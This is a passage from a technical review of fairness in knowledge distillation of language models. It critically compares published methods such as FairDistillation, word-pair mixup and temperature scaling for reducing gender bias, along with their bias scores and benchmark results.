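- **Fine-tuning data.** For IMDB, Delobelle and Berendt set aside 5,000 of the 25,000 training reviews for validation, so their student learned the task from 20,000.

The FairDistillation paper attributes the drop on IMDB to the smaller fine-tuning set. A fifth fewer reviews seems unlikely to lower the score by seven points on its own, and it can't explain the drop on CoLA. The student's random starting weights are a more plausible cause. Across the eight GLUE tasks in the comparison, the FairDistillation student averaged 75.8, which is 3.8 points below DistilBERT's 79.6. DistilBERT's own GLUE average fell by almost as much, 3.69 points, when Sanh and colleagues started it from random values. So the equal-probability rule may have lowered the scores very little,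 but the English experiment can't show this. It also can't show that the rule reduced bias, because the text and the starting weights could also have changed the bias scores.

### Dutch results

The Dutch comparison is better controlled. The teacher is RobBERT, a Dutch model similar to BERT, and the plain student is RobBERTje, from an overlapping research team. Both students have six layers and 74 million parameters and trained on about one gigabyte of text from OSCAR. They may still differ in their starting weights, because RobBERTje follows DistilBERT's recipe, which normally starts the student from the teacher's layers. The two samples of text may also not be identical.

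The ranking difference in the table compares the positions of "he" and "she" in the model's list of likely words for the blank in sentences such as "___ is a doctor". A score of −7.47 means "he" ranks about seven and a half places higher on average.

| Model | Ranking difference | Log probability bias score | DisCo | Book reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | −7.47 | 1.13 | −0.29 | 94.4 | 84.2 |
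| RobBERTje | −6.66 | −0.45 | −0.41 | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| FairDistillation | −3.98 | 1.14 | −0.08 | 92.1 | 82.4 |

The rule lowered scores by at most one point on any of the four Dutch tasks. It also produced most of the reduction in the ranking difference, which plain distillation had barely reduced. RobBERT ranked "she" above "he" for only one profession, and the FairDistillation student did so for 15. But on the log probability bias score, this student was as biased as its teacher, and its score was further from zero than the plain student's.

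Delobelle and Berendt attribute this to the score's correction for how common each pronoun is in general. Suppose the teacher gives "he" 4 times the probability of "she" when the profession is blanked out, and 12 times when it is "doctor". The score is log(12/4), or 1.10. If the rule removes the general preference, the student's ratios might be 1 and 3. The score is still 1.10, since log(3/1) equals log(12/4), although the student's probabilities for "he" and "she" are much closer together. They add that some link between pronouns and professions is acceptable in Dutch, because some job titles are gendered.

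This explains how the score could stay the same while the ranking difference improved. But the remaining preference is specific to doctors, which is what people usually mean by a stereotype. The same reasoning also doesn't explain why the English student, trained with the same kind of rule, scored −0.16.

The plain student's results are also less favourable than they look. It still ranked "he" almost seven places above "she", yet its bias score was negative. It seems to have preferred "he" whatever the profession. The FairDistillation student had a weaker general preference but stronger associations with particular jobs. It is therefore better if the concern is that a model assumes everyone is a man, but the plain student may be better if the concern is that a model treats doctors and nurses differently.

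A small French experiment also gave mixed evidence. Compared with its teacher, CamemBERT, the FairDistillation student's log probability bias score went from 1.99 to −0.85 and its DisCo score from −1.15 to 0.04. Its accuracy on an inference test fell from 82.5 to 75.6. But the experiment did not include a French student trained with plain distillation, which had produced a similar drop in the log probability bias score in both English and Dutch. Delobelle and Berendt call the evaluation exploratory because neither is a native French speaker. They learned from French speakers that the feminine form of a job title can also refer to the wife of a man with that job.

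### Why did plain distillation lower the score?

In *RobBERTje*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2022) trained four plain students and reported a log probability bias score for each. The teacher scored 1.10, the three six-layer students scored −0.50, −0.52 and −0.67, and the four-layer student scored 0.04. The six-layer students differed only in how the researchers had shuffled and joined the training text, and that alone changed the score by up to 0.17. This is more than the 0.11 difference between the two English students, but far less than the 1.59 difference between the two Dutch ones.

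The researchers suggest that learning from the teacher's full predictions acts as regularization, which discourages a model from relying too heavily on any one pattern. Earlier work had found that dropout, another form of regularization, weakens stereotypes. Regularization could explain why the score shrank, but not why it went past zero to −0.5 or lower. Weaker language skills may also play a part, since the four-layer student had the score closest to zero and was also the worst at predicting missing words.

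In an independent test in English, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found the same change of sign. On a list of 60 occupations, the log probability bias score was 0.86 for BERT and −0.46 for DistilBERT. But scores varied even more among undistilled models, with −1.10 for a larger version of BERT and −7.02 for one ALBERT model. Half of the occupations were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, so strong stereotypes in both directions could cancel out. Two versions of WEAT also gave conflicting results, with DistilBERT scoring lower than BERT on one (0.79 against 1.01) and higher on the other (0.58 against 0.33). A negative log probability bias score is therefore weak evidence that distillation made a model fairer.

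### Words of more than one token

FairDistillation can only equalize the probabilities of words that the model stores as single tokens. These include "he" and "she" but not many names. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. A name split in two has no single probability to average, and raising the probability of its first piece would also make every other word that begins with that piece more likely.

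The limit matters most for minority groups, as Delobelle and Berendt acknowledge. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined how BERT's tokenizer divides 5,748 American first names and found that the number of tokens correlates with race and ethnicity. A rule that balanced only single-token names would tend to leave out rarer names, which some groups use more than others. The problem also affects measurement, since *GRADIEND* (2025), a method for finding and changing gender bias inside a model, estimates the probability of each gender by adding up single-token names only.

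In principle, the rule could also include non-binary people, because it can average three or more words. If a teacher gives "he" 0.60, "she" 0.20 and "they" 0.04, the rule would give each word 0.28. But "they" is also plural, so a rule that ignores context would raise the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about several people. Less common pronouns may also be split into several tokens.

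## Which part of the loss adds gender bias, and does blending word pairs remove it?

In DistilBERT, the imitation term seems to add more gender bias than the cosine term, and blending male and female words during training lowers the student's average association score by about a quarter. Both findings come from a short paper by Ahn and colleagues that reports a single number for each setting. Blending lowered scores mainly on tests that use the blended words and had little effect for first names.

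Ahn and colleagues reason that a distilled model differs from its teacher only in size and training loss, so they vary each in turn. Their students also differed from BERT in training on less text, 30% of what DistilBERT used. They report that students trained on this sample kept 98.73% of DistilBERT's performance on GLUE, and that using the sample made no significant difference to the bias scores, though they give no figures for the bias comparison.

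They measure bias with six SEAT tests, where a score of 0 is ideal. The tests cover three pairs of topics: career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. Each pair has one version with gender words, such as "he" and "sister", and one with first names, such as "Paul" and "Amy". May, Wang and colleagues (2019) created SEAT in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* and added the first-name versions to see whether the choice between names and gender words affects the results.

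### Students with fewer layers

In the first experiment, students with fewer layers had higher average scores. The correlation was −0.82, so a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Ahn and colleagues conclude that limited capacity makes gender bias worse, but they do not report a significance test. With six students, for example, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant.

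The experiment includes no small networks trained without a teacher, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of imitation. The paper also gives no GLUE scores for the different depths, so it is unclear how much language ability the shallower students lost. The pattern may not be general, since Hessenthaler and colleagues found that bias usually peaked at four layers and then fell.

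### Students without one of the terms

The second experiment kept the size fixed and removed either the cosine term or the imitation term.

| Test | All three terms | No cosine term | No imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family, names | 1.236 | 1.137 | 1.093 |
| Career or family, gender words | 0.499 | 0.557 | 0.292 |
| Maths or arts, names | 1.428 | 1.316 | 0.139 |
| Maths or arts, gender words | 0.907 | 1.041 | 1.153 |
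| Science or arts, names | 1.347 | 1.237 | 0.653 |
| Science or arts, gender words | 0.534 | 0.475 | 0.852 |
| Average, as published | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.670 |
| GLUE | 76.7 | 76.3 | 75.2 |

The published average of 0.670 seems to be a mistake, because the six scores above it average 0.697, which is still clearly the lowest of the three. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the teacher's predictions improve the student's general language ability but also increase its gender bias.

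The individual tests support a narrower conclusion: in this experiment, the imitation term strengthened the associations of first names but not, on the whole, those of words like "he" and "she". Without the term, the average on the three name tests fell from 1.34 to 0.63, but the average on the three gender-word tests rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The test on maths and names alone accounts for 73% of the total drop across the six tests. The average of the other five falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

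Removing one term while keeping the rest of the training the same gives better evidence of cause than a correlation with size does. But all three students kept the data term, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias comes from the text itself. All three also learned from the teacher through the imitation term, the cosine term or both, so the experiment also doesn't show how biased a student trained on the data term alone would be.

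### Blending "he" with "she"

The proposed remedy adapts mixup, a technique that trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. Mixup normally supplies extra training examples. Ahn and colleagues instead use it to replace the student's input and target whenever one of ten word pairs comes up in the text:

student's input = λ × x(male word) + (1 − λ) × x(female word)

student's target = λ × y(male word) + (1 − λ) × y(female word)

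Here x is the student's input vector for a word, and y is the teacher's raw output scores. Both formulas use the same weight λ, a random number between 0 and 1. For all other words, the student receives the usual input and target.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the input vectors have only two numbers each:

| | "he" | "she" | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's input vector | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (1.4, 1.2) |
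| Teacher's raw score for "he" | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Teacher's raw score for "she" | 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Teacher's raw score for "they" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The student receives a vector between the two words' vectors and learns to score "he" above "she" by 2 points instead of 5. This example blends the teacher's scores for every word in the vocabulary, as ordinary mixup would. The paper doesn't specify whether its method does this or blends only the scores of the two paired words.

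Few blends are close to half and half, because Ahn and colleagues draw λ from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.4, which favours values near 0 and 1. Nearly half of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the student often receives something very close to a single word. That word is equally likely to be the male or the female one, regardless of which appeared in the text. The method therefore has much in common with swapping gendered words at random.

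### Which blends helped

The researchers tried blending the student's input vectors, the teacher's raw scores and the teacher's output embeddings, which are the internal vectors that the cosine term uses. They also debiased a teacher with an existing method by Kaneko and Bollegala, then distilled a student from it. Each of the last two columns below shows the average of the three tests of one kind.

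| Training | Published average | Gender-word tests | Name tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 0.992 | 0.647 | 1.337 |
| Debiased teacher | 0.836 | 0.547 | 1.124 |
| Blended output embeddings | 1.008 | 0.624 | 1.392 |
| Blended scores and output embeddings | 1.034 | 0.862 | 1.207 |
| Blended inputs | 0.830 | 0.325 | 1.327 |
| Blended inputs, scores and output embeddings | 0.796 | 0.341 | 1.252 |
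| Blended inputs and scores (proposed method) | 0.738 | 0.273 | 1.202 |

Blending the inputs alone produced almost two thirds of the proposed method's improvement. This is surprising if the teacher's predictions are the main problem, because the inputs are not part of those predictions. The paper does not test blended scores on their own, so it can't show how much correcting only the imitation term's targets would help.

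Blending the output embeddings gave a slightly worse average than plain distillation. The 0.016 difference could easily be chance, but adding the blended embeddings to the proposed method also worsened its average, raising it from 0.738 to 0.796. Ahn and colleagues had expected blending to bring the genders closer together and say they don't yet know why it did not.

The proposed method left the average GLUE score unchanged at 76.7. Five of the eight tasks got slightly worse, one stayed the same and two improved. The largest change was a gain of 2.2 points on RTE, an inference task, and the average over the other seven fell by about 0.4. RTE scores are noisy. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained BERT five times with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.2 points on RTE, against 0.3 on a sentiment task. Even so, the method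 does little harm to language ability. The paper gives no GLUE score for the student of the debiased teacher, so we can't tell which of the two methods preserves more of that ability.

### The words it blends and the words in the tests

The proposed method lowered all six scores, but by very different amounts.

| Test | Plain distillation | Debiased teacher | Blended inputs and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
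| Career or family, names | 1.236 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Career or family, gender words | 0.499 | 0.294 | 0.062 |
| Maths or arts, names | 1.428 | 1.192 | 1.218 |
| Maths or arts, gender words | 0.907 | 0.509 | 0.447 |
| Science or arts, names | 1.347 | 1.292 | 1.211 |
| Science or arts, gender words | 0.534 | 0.838 | 0.310 |

The average fell by 58% on the gender-word tests and by 10% on the name tests. The most likely reason for the difference is that the training blends many of the words used in the gender-word tests. The paper's appendix lists the ten pairs: woman and man, girl and boy, she and he, mother and father, daughter and son, gal and guy, female and male, her and his, herself and himself, and Mary and John. In the standard word lists, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reprint, these pairs cover 12 of the 16 gender words in the maths test and 8 of the 16 in the science test.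 They cover only one of the 16 first names, John.

The name tests are therefore the better check on whether the student learned anything general about gender, and they show little improvement. A student that treats "he" and "she" alike may still associate Paul with science and Amy with the arts. This would matter for a system that reads job applications, where names are often the clearest sign of gender. Adding more names to the list might help, but the paper reports no test of this.

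Blending's advantage over the debiased teacher is also fragile, because 89% of it comes from the test on science and gender words, where the debiased teacher's student did worse than the plain one. Blending scored lower (better) on four of the six tests, but its average on the other five was 0.82, against 0.84 for the debiased teacher's student. The debiased teacher's student did slightly better on the name tests.

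### Was the plain student more biased than BERT?

The paper's title says that distillation amplifies gender bias, but its tables and appendices give no score for undistilled BERT. Its experiments compare students only with each other, and the paper relies on Silva and colleagues for the claim that distilled models are more biased than their teachers.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran the same six tests on BERT in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* and found an average score of 0.620, lower than any average that Ahn and colleagues report. If the two sets of scores are comparable, plain distillation increased the bias, and blending removed about two thirds of the increase.

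SEAT scores from different studies may not be comparable, because they depend on how researchers extract a sentence's vector from the model. Aribandi and colleagues often got different results from the same copy of BERT when they switched between a vector for the whole sentence and vectors for the test words. *GRADIEND* avoids this problem by testing both models in one study. It reports average SEAT scores of 0.61 ± 0.29 for BERT and 0.80 ± 0.24 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's score is higher, as expected, but the margins overlap widely.

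### How far to trust the scores

The appendix lists the training settings but no repeated runs, so readers can't directly tell which differences are larger than chance. Aribandi and colleagues found that BERT's SEAT results can change with the random seed alone. Their copies of BERT did about equally well on language tasks, but on many SEAT tests some copies scored above zero and others below it, and some results were statistically significant in one copy but not in another.

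There is some reason to trust the fall from 0.992 to 0.738, because it is consistent across all six tests and DistilBERT students should vary less than models trained from scratch. Differences of 0.1 or less between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

SEAT has other weaknesses that more training runs would not fix. Its bland template sentences are supposed to add no meaning of their own, but *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* compared several such templates and found that their results correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. May and colleagues found that BERT showed a highly significant association on the maths test (p = 0.00001) but no significant one on the science test (p = 0.14), although the two stereotypes are much alike. They warn against treating a low score as evidence that a model is unbiased, or average effect sizes as an absolute measure of bias.

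All the bias results in the paper come from SEAT, and other measures can move in the opposite direction. When Meade and colleagues trained BERT further on gender-swapped text, its average SEAT score worsened from 0.620 to 0.722, but its gender score on StereoSet improved slightly, from 60.28% to 59.61%. So the blended student might score better or worse on a test of the words it predicts.

### Later work

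No published study seems to have repeated the loss experiment or the blending on DistilBERT. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) cites amplified bias in distilled models and blending across protected groups as earlier findings, but it does not use blending, which requires group labels that are unavailable in its setting. In 2025, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* described the effect of distillation on debiasing at scale as "largely unexplored".

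The closest independent test of the loss is *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), a study of models that turn text into vectors for matching people with jobs. Yadav fine-tuned one version of the model E5 to imitate a teacher and another to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones, then measured how similar the vectors of men's and women's biographies were within each profession. Higher scores mean less bias. The original model scored 0.776, the version trained on relevance 0.764 and the distilled version 0.599. Lost capacity can't explain the result, because the teacher was E5 itself and the student was therefore no smaller.

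However, the drop may have little to do with gender. Distillation can push all of a model's vectors further apart, which would lower the similarity between any two biographies. When Yadav adjusted for the overall arrangement of the vectors, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed. On StereoSet, the distilled models did favour stereotypes in some categories, including profession for at least one model. But Yadav ran 24 such comparisons and notes that some of the significant results could be due to chance.

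## Do temperature changes and other fairness terms work?

In the one detailed experiment on text, plain distillation at a higher temperature made hate speech classifiers fairer without a fairness term. A fairness term therefore has to beat plain distillation at a well-chosen temperature. None of the methods below has clearly done so, whether it adjusts the temperature, softens the labels, uses feedback from the student or learns from a biased teacher. Most were designed for classifiers, and several have results only on images or tabular data.

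### Hate speech classifiers at nine temperatures

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, distilled BERT into DistilBERT at temperatures from 1 to 9. The models labeled posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as toxic or not, using HateXplain, a dataset that also records which groups each post targets. They gave the imitation term a weight of 0.8 and the data term 0.2. They also trained DistilBERT without a teacher, and repeated every run with five random starts.

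They compared posts that mention a topic, such as race, with posts that don't. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two sets in the share of posts that the classifier flags as toxic. The equalized odds difference treats toxic and harmless posts separately:

equalized odds difference = max(gap in true positive rate, gap in false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts that mention race and 76% of the other toxic posts. It also wrongly flags 15% of the harmless posts that mention race and 10% of the other harmless posts. The gaps are 4 and 5 points, and the score is the larger one, 5. For both measures, 0 is ideal.

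| Model | Accuracy | Gender: equalized odds | Gender: demographic parity | Race: equalized odds | Race: demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT teacher | 75.79 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| DistilBERT, no teacher | 73.28 | 4.79 | 2.87 | 6.41 | 3.16 |
| Student, T = 1 | 73.60 | 4.35 | 2.74 | 6.18 | 3.02 |
| Student, T = 2 | 74.44 | 4.46 | 1.84 | 5.86 | 2.46 |
| Student, T = 5 | 74.12 | 2.97 | 1.23 | 3.78 | 1.97 |
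| Student, T = 7 | 74.58 | 1.66 | 1.09 | 3.31 | 1.54 |
| Student, T = 9 | 73.73 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 2.99 | 1.16 |

As the temperature T rose from 1 to 9, the student's equalized odds difference fell by 71% for gender and 52% for race, while accuracy hardly changed. At T = 9, the student was fairer than its teacher on every measure except equalized odds for race. At T = 1, it was only slightly fairer than the model trained without a teacher, so having a teacher did little for fairness by itself.

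Gupta and colleagues ran their plain baseline at T = 2, and a fairness term that beats plain distillation at that temperature might not beat it at a higher one.

The gender scores compare posts that mention gender with posts that don't, so they wouldn't detect a classifier that flags abuse of women less often than abuse of men. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a demographic parity difference above 0 if one set had a higher share of toxic posts, so Mohammadshahi and Ioannou advise caution with that measure.

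The reported standard deviations also look too small, at 0.03 to 0.12 points for the fairness scores and 0.12 to 0.27 for accuracy. One would expect the fairness scores to vary more than accuracy, because they compare smaller subsets of posts while accuracy averages over all of them. The trend is more reliable evidence, since all four measures improved at almost every step.

### Why a higher temperature might help, and when it stops

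Higher temperatures seem to make students behave more like their teachers. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted the classes on which two models' relative accuracy differed significantly. As the temperature rose from T = 2 to T = 10, the number of classes on which the student differed from its teacher fell from 314 to 86, while the number on which it differed from the same network trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408.

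The loss printed in the paper lacks the usual T² factor. Without it, a higher temperature would weaken the teacher's influence and make the student more like the network trained alone. The opposite happened, so the experiments probably included the factor.

In all three of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's datasets with group labels, the teacher was fairer than the small network trained alone. The students may therefore have become fairer partly by copying a fairer model more closely, in which case a more biased teacher could make students less fair. Copying can't explain why some students became fairer than their teachers. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that the teacher's knowledge helps the student attend to demographic attributes, but they don't test this.

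They tried temperatures of 20, 30 and 40 only on images. One task was to decide whether the person in a photograph was smiling, with fairness measured by the equalized odds difference between younger and older people. This difference was 5.67 at T = 2 and lowest at T = 10, at 4.98. It then rose to 5.12 at T = 20, 5.52 at T = 30 and 6.05 at T = 40, almost as high as the 6.11 of the network trained without a teacher. For text, they reported group scores only up to T = 9, where the scores were still improving, so the best temperature could be above 9.

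The researchers attribute this to an extremely high temperature leaving the student almost nothing to learn from. If a teacher gives a post a 99% probability of being toxic, the student's target is 62% at T = 9 and 53% at T = 40.

A model that predicts words would probably reach this point at a lower temperature, because it divides the probability among thousands of options. Suppose one of BERT's 30,522 tokens has a raw score 10 points above the others, which all have the same score. Its probability is 42% at T = 1, 0.5% at T = 2 and 0.01% at T = 9. The temperatures that worked for a two-way classifier may therefore be far too high for distilling a general language model.

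### A higher temperature for hateful posts only

BAT-KD, short for Bias-Adaptive Temperature Knowledge Distillation, raises the temperature for some examples and not others. Satyam Kumar and Saurabh Jha describe it in *Reasoning About Bias*, a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). It keeps the ordinary distillation loss and changes only the temperature:

T = 1.2 × base temperature for hateful examples, and T = base temperature for the rest

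The higher temperature is meant to soften the teacher's predictions where they are most likely to be biased, but the change is small. If the base temperature is 2 and the teacher assigns a 95% probability to a post being hateful, the higher temperature lowers the student's target from 81% to 77%.

Kumar and Jha distilled BERT into DistilBERT on a public set of tweets labelled as hateful or not. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, recall is the share of hateful tweets that the model flags, and F1 combines the two.

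| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT teacher | 89.80 | 94.43 | 85.73 | 89.98 |
| DistilBERT student with BAT-KD | 79.60 | 83.54 | 74.62 | 75.60 |

The student's F1 does not match its precision and recall. F1 is normally their harmonic mean, which would be 78.8 here. The student also lost 10 points of accuracy, whereas the HateXplain students lost at most about 2.

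Kumar and Jha state that BAT-KD beats ordinary temperature scaling by 3–5%, but they give no scores for a plainly distilled student. They also do not report results for a student trained at 1.2 times the base temperature on every example. That control is essential because raising the temperature uniformly can help by itself. When Mohammadshahi and Ioannou raised the temperature from 5 to 6 for all examples, also a factor of 1.2, the equalized odds difference for gender fell from 2.97 to 2.16.

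The paper also doesn't compare social groups. It treats recall as a fairness measure, on the grounds that a fair system should not miss harmful content. But overall recall can't show whether a classifier protects some groups better than others.

Another problem is that the "bias type" BAT-KD uses to set the temperature has two values, "hate" and "not", which appear to be the same as the labels the classifier is learning. Such classifiers wrongly flag some harmless posts for mentioning a social group, as in the experiments of Chvasta and colleagues. Those posts are labelled "not", so BAT-KD leaves the teacher's predictions for them unchanged.

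Selectively adjusting the teacher's influence is still a reasonable idea. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation can reduce accuracy on some subgroups, such as classes with few examples, because the student copies and amplifies the teacher's errors. Their remedy also reduces the teacher's influence. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* adjusts the weight of the distillation loss for each example.

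### Soft labels from an overfitted teacher

In *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, Chai, Jang and Wang (2022) try to improve fairness when people's race or gender hasn't been recorded. They train a large teacher until it overfits (fits its training examples too closely), then distil it into a smaller student. They use the ordinary distillation loss, with a weight of α on the imitation term and 1 − α on the data term.

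Chai and colleagues argue that the method works by reweighting the examples. For a two-way choice, let y be the true label (0 or 1), t the teacher's probability for class 1, and z₁ − z₀ the student's raw score for class 1 minus its score for class 0. Compared with training on the true labels alone, the loss changes by

α × (y − t) × (z₁ − z₀)

For example, when y = 1, t = 0.7 and α = 0.5, a 2-point lead for the right class raises the student's loss by 0.3, and a 2-point lead for the wrong class lowers it by 0.3. Chai and colleagues conclude that training gives more weight to difficult examples that the student gets right and less to those it gets wrong. They expect disadvantaged groups to benefit most from this.

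That account is only partly convincing, because a larger loss does not always push the student harder towards the right answer. In this example, the soft label lowers the combined target from 1 to 0.85. A student that favours the right class by 2 points gives it a probability of 0.88. The true label alone would push that class's score up by 0.12, but the combined target pushes it down by 0.03, which makes the student less confident. For the student that favours the wrong class, the upward push on the right class shrinks from 0.88 to 0.73, as the argument predicts.

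Chai and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years, New Adult contains people's incomes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The table gives the equalized odds difference, in percent.

| Prediction and groups compared | Overfitted teacher | Student, no teacher | Student, ordinary soft labels | Student, linear soft labels |
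|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39.64 | 38.34 | 21.32 | 20.31 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 34.41 | 20.25 | 14.32 | 15.13 |
| Income, by race | 17.76 | 14.43 | 10.34 | 10.57 |
| Income, by gender | 24.47 | 18.82 | 12.23 | 11.59 |
| Attractiveness, by gender | 31.47 | 26.42 | 11.43 | 10.62 |
| Gender, by age | 17.46 | 17.32 | 10.13 | 9.64 |

Distillation made the student fairer in all six cases and lowered its accuracy by roughly one point. The teachers were less fair than the students trained alone, so copying a fairer teacher can't explain the improvement. This also makes that explanation less likely for the temperature results, although the data and models are different.

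The last two columns come closest to comparing plain distillation with a modified version. Ordinary soft labels come from the usual formula with a temperature. The linear version rescales the teacher's raw scores linearly, from 0.5 for the least certain example in a class to 1 for the most certain. The printed formula runs up to 1.5, apparently because a factor of one half is missing. Linear labels did better in four cases and worse in two, but all the differences were about one point or less, within the reported margins. The study has no student of a normally trained teacher, so it doesn't show whether overfitting the teacher helps.

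A preliminary experiment without a teacher suggests why soft labels might improve fairness. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With yes-or-no labels, the equalized odds difference for gender was 16.65. Random soft labels on the correct side of the threshold lowered it only to 15.57, but labels that reflected how far each person's income was from $50,000 lowered it to 12.37. The benefit seems to come mostly from information about which cases are borderline.

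Giving the imitation term more weight generally made Chai and colleagues' students fairer, but in Ahn and colleagues' study of DistilBERT, the imitation term seemed to add bias. Both results could be correct, since the first concerns the error rates of classifiers and the second concerns associations that a language model picks up from general text. However, Chai and colleagues didn't test on text, so their result is weak evidence about distilled language models.

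### Feedback from the student, and ideas from image models

BIRD, short for Bias-Aware Distillation, lets the student's own fairness influence what it learns from the teacher. Java, Jandial and Agarwal (2023), in *Towards Fair Knowledge Distillation using Student Feedback*, collect this feedback through meta-learning, in which one training process adjusts another. Such methods usually take a trial step and then correct it. In general form:

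trial student = student − step size × gradient of the weighted distillation loss

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the trial student's unfairness

The second approach changes the weights so that the next step produces a fairer student. This could correct biases that nobody anticipated, whereas a rule for "he" and "she" corrects only those two words. But it requires a measure of unfairness, and a student can improve on that measure without becoming fairer in other ways.

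Java and colleagues report that BIRD outperforms existing distillation methods on three fairness datasets. Their code, published as AikyamLab's *Towards Bridging the Gap for Fairness in Knowledge Distillation*, runs each method five times and includes plain distillation as a baseline, which is the right comparison. The code's experiments use face photographs from CelebA. Some of the models, such as CLIP, can process text as well as images, but results on faces are weak evidence of how a language model handles words like "nurse" and "doctor".

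Another baseline in that code comes from Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*. Their penalty pulls the student's internal vectors for every social group towards the same target, the average of the teacher's vectors across groups:

loss = data term + λ × total distance between each group's vectors and the teacher's average

One penalty thus replaces both the imitation term and a fairness term, so the two don't have to be balanced. It improved both accuracy and fairness over the original teacher on three image datasets. The teacher and student had the same structure, so the method made the model fairer but not smaller. Gupta and colleagues' merged predictions are a similar approach for language models.

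*MST-KD* (2024) trains four face recognition teachers, each specialized in one ethnicity, and distils them into one student. The same idea could apply to dialects or languages, but the published test used faces. The nearest equivalent for language is the two-teacher method of Al Ali and colleagues.

### A teacher that shows what to avoid

BATED does work on language models, but its teacher is there to help the model identify bias. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *BATED*, first train a deliberately biased teacher. They then use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and learns to reconstruct it, to split the language model's internal vectors into a "biased" part and a "fair" part. The teacher guides the biased part, while the fair part learns the task. In outline, a loss of this kind has three components:

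loss = task loss on the fair part + mismatch between the biased part and the teacher + reconstruction loss

The third component keeps the two parts from losing information in the original vector. The method has the advantage of not requiring labels for which group each training example concerns.

Plain distillation would be a strange baseline here, because a student that copied the biased teacher would become more biased. A better control is the same language model trained on the same task without the teacher. Li and colleagues tested seven language models on three tasks and report that their method did better overall than the leading debiasing methods, in both fairness and task performance. These results suggest that a biased teacher can help debias an existing model, but they don't establish that adding one would improve the distillation of a smaller model.

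Stereotypes may also be hard to separate cleanly from factual gender, because Veloso and Schütze found that the two overlap inside language models.

### Larger models and students that learn from their own text

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, seems to be the largest teacher in the experiments that used a fairness term to distil a text model into a smaller one. Al Ali and colleagues worked with models of several billion parameters, but those models take speech as input and the students were no smaller than the originals. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* includes a 1.2-billion-parameter student of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, but does not target social bias.

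On-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own passages, raises a separate problem. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss as

loss = average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability), over text written by the student

The reverse KL divergence penalizes the student for writing things the teacher considers unlikely, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out things the teacher would sometimes write. It could therefore exaggerate a stereotype. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", the teacher gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3. A student that always writes "she" has a loss of only log(1/0.7), or 0.36. With the usual forward KL divergence, its loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to a word the teacher sometimes uses. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have zero loss either way, so the risk is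 greatest when the student lacks the capacity to match it.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that on-policy students inherit their teachers' biases and failure modes. It studied models that process images and text, and the biases it reports are not necessarily social.

Some fairness terms should transfer to on-policy distillation. Developers could merge predictions, as Gupta and colleagues do, on passages the student generates. Adding swapped training text would be harder because the student generates the text as it learns, though developers could still balance the prompts. It is unclear whether anyone has tested either approach against plain on-policy distillation.

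## Would removing bias before or after distillation do as well?

Correcting a plainly distilled student afterwards can probably do about as well as a fairness term, with fewer resources. Debiasing the teacher first looks less reliable, because the student may not pick up the correction. Much of the evidence is indirect. The largest study of debiased teachers examines misleading shortcuts in data, and a new method for repairing students targets truthfulness and ethics.

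### Debiasing the teacher first

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* covers eight debiasing methods and four families of network, each in five sizes. It uses BERT and T5 for text tasks and ResNet and ViT for image tasks. "Bias" here means reliance on a shortcut, a clue that usually gives the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task.

One task is natural language inference. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words often imply each other, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. Such a model fails on pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". In one image task, the model must decide whether a celebrity is blond, and can use the person's gender as a shortcut.

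Several of the text methods first train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, for example by showing it only the second sentence of each pair. The main model then learns less from examples that the weak model gets right. One image method retrains the network's last layer on balanced data.

For each debiasing method, the researchers trained a large model, a small model without a teacher, and a small student model that learned from the large one. They seem to have also applied the debiasing method to the students during distillation, since they attribute part of the students' weakness to combining debiasing with distillation. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of plain distillation from a debiased teacher.

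The researchers also tried three remedies:

- **Better data:** they trained both teacher and student on text generated and filtered to weaken the shortcuts, or on images with equal numbers from each group.
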